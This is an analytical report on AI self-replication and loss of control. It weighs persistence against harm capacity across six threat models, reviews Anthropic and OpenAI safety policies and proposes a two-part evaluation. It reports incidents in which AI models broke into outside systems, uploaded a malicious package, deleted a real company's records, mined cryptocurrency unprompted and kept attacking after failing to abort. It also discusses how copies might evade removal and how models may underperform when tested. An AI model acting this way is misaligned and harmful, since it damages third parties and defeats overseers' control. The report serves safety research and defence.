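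- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated outside accounts and stopped when it realised they were real.
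- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task.

Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and involved a single instance of Claude. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. It discovered the January incident only in August, but the delay didn't prolong the intrusion, because the run had ended within a day and a half. The package that Mythos 5 uploaded could have outlasted its run, but it was not a copy of Claude.

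The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it seems, because the model continued the attack in most cases when Anthropic reran the situation from different points.

### A fast, severe attack

An attack that wipes a hospital's records does its damage once, so the attacker has to survive only until it finishes. OpenAI's agents needed 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. By the survival formula given earlier, a copy has a 97% chance of lasting 13 hours at a removal rate of 0.05 per day. To cut that chance to 50%, defenders would have to remove copies fast enough that the average copy lasted only 19 hours, instead of the 20 days implied by Mandiant's median dwell time.

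The minimum harm capacity is high because one attempt has to do all the damage. NotPetya showed that software can do billions of dollars of damage within hours. The best evidence of this capacity in AI systems is GPT-6.2 Astra's success against AISI's hardest test network, which had no active defenders. The real incidents were much milder. The clearest case of destruction, Opus 4.7's deletion of a company's records, was far smaller in scale than NotPetya.

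Defenders can stop the attack before it starts by fixing flaws and limiting what each account can change. Backups that no networked machine can delete would make the damage reversible. A quick response can also help if the attack takes most of a day, but would help much less if it takes an hour. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

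### A population that mainly uses resources

Some copies might take computing power, electricity and bandwidth but otherwise leave their hosts alone. The minimum harm capacity of such a population is close to zero. To last, it has to replace the copies it loses or occupy machines where almost nobody removes anything.

Small costs can add up. If a million infected television boxes each use 5 cents of electricity a day, the total is about $18 million a year. Each owner loses only $18 a year, which is too little for most people to notice or investigate. Copies on data-centre GPUs would be easier to notice. If 1,000 copies each took up one H100, at about $71 a day in lost rental, they would cost the chips' owners about $26 million a year and give them a strong reason to look for the cause.

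Conficker and the television-box botnets are good evidence that nearly harmless software can last for years. There is much less evidence about AI. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue Are Becoming Increasingly* (2026) describes an agent developed by a team affiliated with Alibaba. The team's training servers produced traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, although nobody had prompted the agent to mine. The team learned of the activity from security alerts and at first treated it as a conventional security incident. The case suggests that an agent may take resources without instructions, but it involved one agent on its developer's own servers, not a population that had to survive.

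These copies are hard to defend against because the people who could remove them have little reason to do so. Automatic updates and spending limits on cloud accounts would reduce the need for anyone to notice them. Internet providers can also restrict infected customers' connections without waiting for the owner to act, as in the Mirai experiment.

### Sustained crime or disruption

Fraud, extortion and repeated attacks on websites need both persistence and harm capacity, because the damage builds up with each day that each copy runs. If each copy does $50 of damage a day, $100 million of damage takes two million copy-days, or about 5,500 copies running for a year. With a removal rate of 0.1 per day, the population would have to replace about 550 copies every day to stay that large. At $500 of damage a day, a tenth as many copies would be enough.

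Emotet and the Mirai family kept causing such damage for years, but people ran them. People are now using AI agents in similar ways. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic described several cases in September in which criminals and state-backed hackers automated their attacks with swarms of agents. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents.

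These cases are better evidence of harm capacity than of persistence. A theft of records can be serious without being part of a lasting campaign, and human attackers can replace any agents they lose. No known incident in 2026 involved an AI population carrying on a criminal campaign by itself. The Hugging Face intrusion, the longest with a published timeline, lasted less than five days.

Defenders can prevent harm by removing copies or by making each copy less effective, for example by freezing stolen money. The two measures reinforce each other when copies pay for their own servers, because a copy that can't collect its money soon loses its server. Closing accounts at one AI company is less dependable. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says some attackers switched to open-source models after Claude's safeguards hindered them.

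### Growth to the scale of a state or large company

A population of capable copies could in principle grow until it rivalled governments or the largest companies, but only if its reproduction number stayed above 1 for a long time. At the earlier copying rate of 0.12 per day and removal rate of 0.1 per day, 100 copies would take about 15 months to become a million. If defenders raised the removal rate to 0.13 after 200 days, the population would peak at about 5,500 and then halve roughly every 70 days.

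The population would also need a great deal of hardware. Running a million copies of Qwen3.6-27B, each on its own A100, would cost about $13 billion a year at $1.50 an hour per GPU. Copies could share GPUs, but each would then run more slowly. Household devices are a poor substitute for data-centre GPUs. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a botnet of two million devices has the computing power of 40 H100s. At that rate, it would take five billion devices to match a data centre with 100,000 H100s.

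No incident comes close to this scale. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and their activity faded within days. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists agent populations that replicate or capture shared infrastructure among possible failures, but doesn't estimate how likely this failure is.

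Slow growth gives defenders many chances to intervene, and they only have to keep the reproduction number below 1, not find every copy. Deciding who should act may be harder. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents operate across public infrastructure, the available controls are beyond the reach of any single organisation. Hosting companies, model providers and payment companies would therefore need to share information and act together, preferably while the population is still small.

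### A worm released by people, and copies inside a developer

When people release a worm, they supply the motive, so it matters little whether an AI system would replicate on its own initiative. The worm's reproduction number has to exceed 1 during the outbreak, but the population doesn't have to last, because they can release the worm again if every copy disappears within a week. The minimum harm capacity depends on what they want. Stealing a few passwords takes very little, while disabling a country's hospitals takes a great deal.

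WannaCry and NotPetya are strong evidence that worms can spread quickly and do severe damage. Guan and colleagues' experiment shows that a worm can also carry an AI model, although its test network had no security team. AI can also help build a worm without being part of it. Sabin describes how researchers at the security company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the messaging app WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything. A worm like this could do great harm even if no AI system was running when it spread.

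Patches can stop a worm that relies on known flaws, and blocking connections between machines can slow one that uses new flaws. If the worm depends on a few machines with GPUs to run its model, defenders can concentrate on those. Arresting the people responsible prevents them from releasing it again, but others may already have the code, as with Mirai.

Unauthorised copies inside an AI developer's systems, which fit Sourbut's category of insider infiltration, would only have to go unnoticed until they had done their damage. Their capacity for harm would come mainly from their access to those systems. The developer could therefore prevent the harm by keeping track of every running copy and limiting what each one can access.

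### Amodei's botnet warning

Amodei's warning of September 2026 involves both persistence and harm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes his worry that a swarm might take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. He warned that this could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and more as AI improves.

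The security specialists who spoke to Axios disagreed with one another, and most of the doubts concerned survival and scale. Numa Dhamani, of the security company iVerify, thought taking over the whole internet was nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Controlling every network is far beyond anything AI agents have shown. It is a much weaker claim that they could run a botnet that infects millions of devices and comes back after takedowns, as BADBOX has already done without AI.

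Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, argued that AI botnets have a weakness that ordinary ones lack, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its operators little once it has infected a device, but an AI botnet also needs a model and computing power. The provider of a commercial model can monitor the botnet and cut it off, while attackers who use an open model have to pay for computing.

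Lee's argument is convincing for commercial models but less so for open ones. A worm can steal computing power, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, although few machines have suitable GPUs. An AI botnet also doesn't need a model on every device. In the Hugging Face attack, agents on OpenAI's computers directed small programs on 41 servers. Similarly, 1,000 agents at $30 a day each could direct a botnet of television boxes for about $11 million a year. GreedyRat's operators earned too little to pay for this, but Conficker's scareware scheme took in more than enough. However, defenders could stop such a botnet by cutting off the agents, just as Conficker stopped receiving orders when it lost its command domains.

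The claim about survival therefore has little direct evidence. No published study has measured how fast defenders would remove AI copies. Irregular's comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that models can get better at hacking without getting better at hiding. Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and objected to predictions that skip the steps between a concept and reality. His objection is fair when applied to survival, because Amodei gave few details about how the botnet would withstand attempts to remove it.

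The claim about damage has more support. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Axios that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. NotPetya, which reached its first victims through a single accounting program, is a precedent. Mythos 5's malicious package also spread through a software supplier's channel, though it reached only 15 systems. Although Madduluri was describing persistent swarms, an attack through a software provider may need only a few hours of access.

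Events since September have strengthened this part of the warning. AISI's results for the two Astra models came in December. If progress continues at its recent pace, an open-weight model should match the stronger Astra model at hacking by about June 2027, which is within the period Amodei named.

Even so, hundreds of billions of dollars would far exceed any known precedent. The low end, $200 billion, is 20 times the estimate for NotPetya and 12 times the total losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2024. Sourbut estimates that cyberattacks cost trillions of dollars a year worldwide, and by that measure $200 billion would be a modest increase. But totals that large depend heavily on what counts as a cost, so the comparison with NotPetya is probably more useful.

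Sabin also notes the objection that the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test with their safety classifiers switched off. OpenAI later found that its ordinary product software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. This makes a commercial model in normal use less likely to start such a swarm by accident, but it offers no protection against a criminal who runs an open-weight model.

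The full warning requires both claims to be true, so it is less likely than either alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a botnet has a 10% chance of lasting, severe damage has a 30% chance of occurring, and the two are independent. The chance of both is then 3%, while the chance of severe damage without a lasting botnet is 27%. So someone can doubt that a botnet would last and still take the threat of severe damage seriously.

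### The six threat models compared

| Threat model | Minimum persistence | Minimum harm capacity | Evidence so far | What would break the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fast, severe attack | A window of hours or days | High, because one attempt does all the damage | NotPetya; AI success on test networks; limited damage in real AI incidents | Fixing flaws, limiting permissions and protecting backups |
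| Lasting population that mainly uses resources | Replacement of lost copies, or very slow removal | Close to zero | Conficker and television-box botnets; no known AI population | Automatic updates, spending limits and restricted connections |
| Sustained crime or disruption | Weeks or months | Enough for repeated damage | Botnets run by people; attackers who use groups of AI agents | Removing copies and blocking their income |
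| Growth to rival states or large companies | A reproduction number above 1 for a long period, with enough hardware | High | No known case; about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI had launched them | Keeping the reproduction number below 1 through joint action by companies |
| Worm released by people | A reproduction number above 1 during the outbreak; people can release it again | Whatever the attackers' goal requires | WannaCry and NotPetya; an AI worm in a laboratory | Patches, blocked connections and arrests |
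| Unauthorised copies inside a developer's systems | Long enough to do the damage unnoticed | Depends mainly on the access the systems give | Still hypothetical, according to Sourbut | Tracking every running copy and limiting its access |

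## How evaluations, safety policies and response plans treat the two

The six threat models require different amounts of persistence and harm capacity, so a policy that treats replication as a single ability can lead to misjudging several of them. Anthropic and OpenAI both first treated replication as a danger sign in itself. Their main safety policies now rely on thresholds for severe harm, and neither company's policy makes replication alone a reason to hold back a model.

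### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Autonomous replication and adaptation was one of the triggers for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of security and deployment safeguards.

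In October 2024, version 2.0 reduced the trigger to a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would evaluate the model further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would no longer apply them automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that replication at the levels it first considered did not warrant ASL-3.

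That reasoning is consistent with separating persistence from harm, since a system that can copy itself but do little else may be only a nuisance. But the changelog doesn't include a higher level of replication that would require the safeguards.

Air and colleagues point out that Version 3.0 dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since July, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers automated research, and one covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The last comes closest to replication. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that could use their access to sensitive assets for sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely. Unauthorised copies inside an AI developer could meet that description, but a copy that nobody relies on, running on a hijacked server, would not.

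Anthropic attributes the rewrite to competition, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one company paused while less careful ones continued. This explains why Anthropic no longer promises to meet its full recommendations alone, but not why it removed replication from the list.

Restoring the old trigger may add little for now unless Anthropic attaches new safeguards to it. Anthropic already maintains ASL-3 protections because of the weapons thresholds, and these include security controls that would also make it harder for a model's weights to leave the company.

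### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI used to track replication as part of a broader category called model autonomy. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split that category into three. Self-improvement is now a tracked category, so OpenAI tests for it and requires safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories, for which the company develops threat models and tests. OpenAI said this was because the threat models for these two risks were not yet mature enough.

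OpenAI's framework defines autonomous replication to require both persistence and harm. A model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources, and also to commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. OpenAI sets severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If each copy caused $50 of damage a day, it would take about 11 million copies running for a year to cause $200 billion in damage. A population of copies that nobody could remove, but whose only harm was $10 billion in losses, would fall outside the definition.

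The definition also excludes harm done with abilities from a tracked category, such as hacking. Palisade's agents spread by hacking, so OpenAI would presumably assess a similar system under cybersecurity, where the thresholds concern attacks rather than how long copies last.

OpenAI makes a risk a tracked category only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persistence alone would probably not meet these conditions, because botnets were already lasting for years in 2021 and a slow-growing population does no immediate harm. It could still count as impossible to remedy, but that depends on the removal rate, which nobody has measured. This lack of evidence helps keep replication out of the category that OpenAI tests most closely, although the company has committed to developing better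 tests.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, following the Hugging Face intrusion and early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and requires about 20% extra computing. The model that escaped had no such monitoring.

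An alert within 30 minutes would arrive before an agent finished a typical copying step in Palisade's four-machine chain, which took 54 minutes. However, the monitoring covers only OpenAI's own computers, so it could help prevent an escape but would not affect the removal rate afterwards.

In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the company's first Critical rating, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December.

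OpenAI also wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It divides loss-of-control abilities into three tiers. One example in the top tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand "against active countermeasures". This is close to treating persistence as an ability in its own right, because the model doesn't have to cause damage to qualify. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

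The same document sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If each copy caused $50 in losses a day, about 55,000 copies would cause $1 billion in losses in a year. It is unclear whether a year of small frauds by those copies would count as a single incident.

### The EU code and Google DeepMind

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess and mitigate, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's document for the code describes the risk as an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A system that nobody can shut down would meet this description before it had harmed anyone.

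Google DeepMind reserves its strictest governance for Critical Capability Levels. It narrowed their definitions to focus on the most serious threats (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. If the new levels cover abilities worth watching before they become critical, as the name suggests, replication would be a good candidate for one.

| Policy | Treatment of replication | Is harm part of the test? |
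|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Trigger for ASL-3 safeguards | No |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | Checkpoint that prompts more evaluation | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | No threshold of its own | Yes, every threshold concerns a route to catastrophe |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (2025) | Research category | Yes, thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars |
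| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Expansion against countermeasures is an example in the top loss-of-control tier | Not for the tier; the document sets a separate harm level |

### Did the thresholds loosen as ability rose?

Critics objected to the changes as they happened. A 2024 post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, complained that the new version barely mentioned replication and did not mention models copying out their own weights. The earlier version had aimed at "containment", which covered both theft of the weights and escape by the model, while the new one dealt only with security. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that hacking was the only category that triggered safeguards against a misaligned model.

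The timing supports part of this criticism. Success on the AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, while both companies reduced the role of replication in their policies. Anthropic then removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds in February 2026, the month it released Claude Opus 4.6. Palisade published its 81% result for that model three months later.

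This doesn't show that the companies changed the rules because their models were about to break them. Anthropic gave its reason in 2024, 16 months before Opus 4.6, and the Palisade results came after the last change. It is also reasonable to drop a trigger that would apply equally to harmless and catastrophic replicators.

Not replacing it with a measure of persistence is harder to justify. A developer can correct or withdraw a dangerous model on its own servers, but not a copy that has escaped and survives elsewhere. The omission may also have wider effects because, according to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

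### What evaluations measure

Some tests of autonomy don't involve copying. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* includes a dispute about one such test, which had five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model solved a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the warning level by solving half of them. Reaching that level suggests that a model can do long pieces of work alone, but it doesn't show how long the model's copies would last or what they would do to people.

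Tests of replication itself mostly score component skills, as RepliBench does, or check whether a new copy works, as Palisade's does. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory come closer to testing persistence in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which includes scenarios where a model has limited resources and faces repeated threats of termination. These threats make the test more realistic, but they are scripted, whereas a security team would search for hidden copies and learn from the ones it found.

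The Shanghai researchers also tested hacking, using 32 environments for autonomous attacks. They drew on a pool of 13 models for the whole study, so it comes unusually close to measuring both replication and the capacity for harm. But they tested hacking and replication in separate experiments, so a model could do well in both and still be unable to attack anyone and keep its copies running on limited hardware at the same time.

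Combining the best scores from different studies would be worse, because those scores may describe systems that cannot exist together. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both spread a weaker model rather than themselves.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including replication, deception and self-preservation. Three of the reviewers rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered the whole ability, and would apply outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence on replication "Speculative" because the only two studies that qualified had opposite results. None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether it would apply outside the laboratory.

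"Speculative" describes the quality of the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability. The review covers AI systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the models in the 2026 experiments. Palisade's four-machine chain is strong evidence that some models can copy themselves on weak targets, but it adds no evidence about survival. The eight properties don't include the amount of damage, and the review doesn't model how the properties combine.

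### Defining loss of control by the cost of regaining it

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the most widely supported assessment of AI risks, with an advisory panel that includes nominees from more than 30 countries. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more AI systems and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible".

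The definition requires persistence, since a system that is cheap and easy to stop wouldn't qualify, but it doesn't specify an amount of damage. A copy that wiped a hospital's records would not count if it lost power the same afternoon. Harmless copies on millions of television boxes might count if removing them were expensive enough.

The cost of removing a population of AI copies is also different from how long it survives. Conficker lasted for years partly because few people tried hard to remove it, and an AI population may survive for the same reason even if removing it would cost little. If a manufacturer became able to delete every copy with one software update, the case might immediately stop meeting the definition.

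Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition because he believes it limits the subject to catastrophic and existential risks, but its wording doesn't imply that limit. He accepts in a footnote that even cases where regaining control is impossible would vary in severity, so the difficulty of recovery isn't a reliable measure of the damage.

Stix and colleagues' *Loss of Control Playbook* plots severity against persistence. As Uuk and colleagues summarise it, it names three degrees of loss of control: deviation, where both are low; bounded, where severity is high and persistence is low; and strict, where both are high. It has no name for a mild but lasting case, the kind that the history of botnets makes most plausible.

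Some of the February report's statements about AI ability are now out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer work. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was reliably completing the Zero Energy attack, which typically took it more than 15 hours. The report also described attackers using AI tools for help, but in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

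These results raise estimates of harm capacity much more than estimates of persistence. The report's definition of loss of control doesn't depend on them, because a model can become far better at hacking without becoming harder to stop.

### Containment and neutralisation

Gruetzemacher divides the response to an escaped system into two steps. Containment stops it from operating freely, for example by cutting off its computing power or network access, and "survival in a contained state is permissible". Neutralisation then removes the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions. He warns that dormant copies could otherwise start again.

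Whether a response succeeds depends on whether its goal is to remove every copy or to contain them. The Conficker takedown failed at removal, since millions of machines still carried the worm, but it largely succeeded at containment because most of those machines could no longer receive commands.

Different actions can also be better for each goal. Suppose 10,000 copies each do $50 of damage a day, make no new copies, and are removed at a rate of 0.1 per day. They would do $5 million of damage in total. Doubling the removal rate would halve that to $2.5 million. If blocking the copies' payments and connections cut each copy's daily damage by 90%, the total would fall to $500,000 even if removal were no faster.

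But about 500 copies would remain after 30 days of containment, compared with 25 under faster removal. If defenders then lifted the restrictions, the 500 could resume their damage and perhaps begin copying themselves. Containment is therefore a good first goal if defenders can keep it in place until they have dealt with the remaining copies.

The right response also depends on how the incident began. For accidental failures, such as automated systems that overload one another, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which stop activity automatically and are easy to reset, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. For a system that resists control, he proposes measures that people escalate deliberately, from closer monitoring and isolation to shutting down networks, denying computing power and finally shutting off electricity.

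The strongest measures could do more harm than the incident. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could lead to a supply-chain catastrophe, and that power cuts could affect life-support equipment. He would accept catastrophic collateral damage only to prevent an existential outcome. He also cites Vermeer's 2025 analysis for the research organisation RAND, which examined three global options: specialised AI tools, an internet shutdown, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics over a wide area.

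Evidence that a population is hard to remove isn't enough on its own to justify options like these. The million television boxes in the earlier example would waste about $18 million of electricity a year, so a $1 billion shutdown that removed them would take about 55 years to pay for itself. If the same boxes might later cause $200 billion in damage, the shutdown would be worth its cost as long as it reduced the probability of that damage by more than half a percentage point. The decision depends almost entirely on an estimate of harm, which can't be derived from the size of the population.

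Gruetzemacher does not cover how defenders would detect an incident and confirm what it is. This is a large omission for persistence, because an intruder can stay for weeks or months before anyone notices, and no response can start until then. His proposals for resilience, such as backup power and food supplies, would reduce the harm from an attack and make a drastic shutdown less dangerous.

### A two-part assessment

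An assessment that kept persistence and harm separate would report at least four results, all for the same system on the same hardware and network.

| Result | What testers would record | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Survival over time | The share of copies still running each day while a security team looks for them | How fast defenders remove copies, and whether they find them singly or in groups |
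| Cost per copy | Daily running costs and the cost of replacing a lost copy | How much income the population needs |
| Damage per copy-day | Money taken, data lost and services interrupted on the test network | How much ongoing damage to expect |
| Time for the worst single act | Hours from start to finish, and the share of attempts that succeed | Whether defenders could respond in time |

Testers would also need the copying rate, which existing experiments measure in part. They could use simulated bank accounts and invented records to measure damage without hurting anyone, although putting a dollar value on the damage would require judgement.

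Two invented systems show how the results would be useful. Each begins with 100 copies, does $5 of damage per copy per day, and has a 2% chance of completing its worst act if it survives long enough. The fast system needs 6 hours to complete the act and has a copying rate of 0.05 and a removal rate of 0.2. The slow system needs 60 days and has a copying rate of 0.015 and a removal rate of 0.02. The last two columns assume that each original copy tries once and that the outcomes are independent.

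| System | Expected ongoing damage | Chance that at least one copy completes the worst act | The same chance if defenders double the removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | About $3,300 | 85% | 84% |
| Slow | $100,000 | 45% | 17% |

A test of survival alone would rank the slow system as more dangerous, while a test of the worst act alone would rank the fast one higher. Defenders with both results would know that faster removal is worthwhile against the slow system but nearly useless against the fast one, which they would have to stop in advance by fixing flaws and protecting backups.

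### The case against it

One objection is that the new numbers would be too uncertain to use. If the 100-removal trial suggested earlier measured a removal rate of 0.1, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.12. With a copying rate of 0.08, 100 initial copies would be expected to accumulate about 2,500 copy-days at the upper end of that range, and the expected total would have no limit at the lower end. Even a well-run trial might not show whether the population would die out, and estimating the damage would add more uncertainty.

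This is a strong argument against publishing a single figure for expected damage, but a weaker one against publishing the separate results with their ranges, because a single rating of "high" or "low" depends on the same unknown quantities and hides them. Defenders who saw a range from 2,500 copy-days to unlimited growth would at least know that a small improvement in removal could make a large difference.

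Making tests realistic is harder. Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions. Guan and colleagues, for example, had good reason to leave concealment out of their worm. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might hold back when tested for either survival or damage. OpenAI's framework allows a conservative upper estimate of the abilities of models that underperform on purpose, and testers could make similar estimates for both.

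The most serious objection is that a low harm score could lead people to dismiss persistence too early. A harmless population may become harmful later, and people would miss the period when it is small and easiest to remove if they followed a rule that ignores replication until it causes severe harm.

A two-part assessment can reduce this risk if a low harm score never cancels a high persistence score, and if the harm score expires. Open-weight models are so close behind the best closed ones that a harm score could be out of date within six months. Anthropic already publishes risk reports on its models every three to six months, which would be about the right interval for repeating the harm tests. Testers would need to repeat the persistence tests when the copies gained a new way to spread or hide, or when defenders changed their methods.
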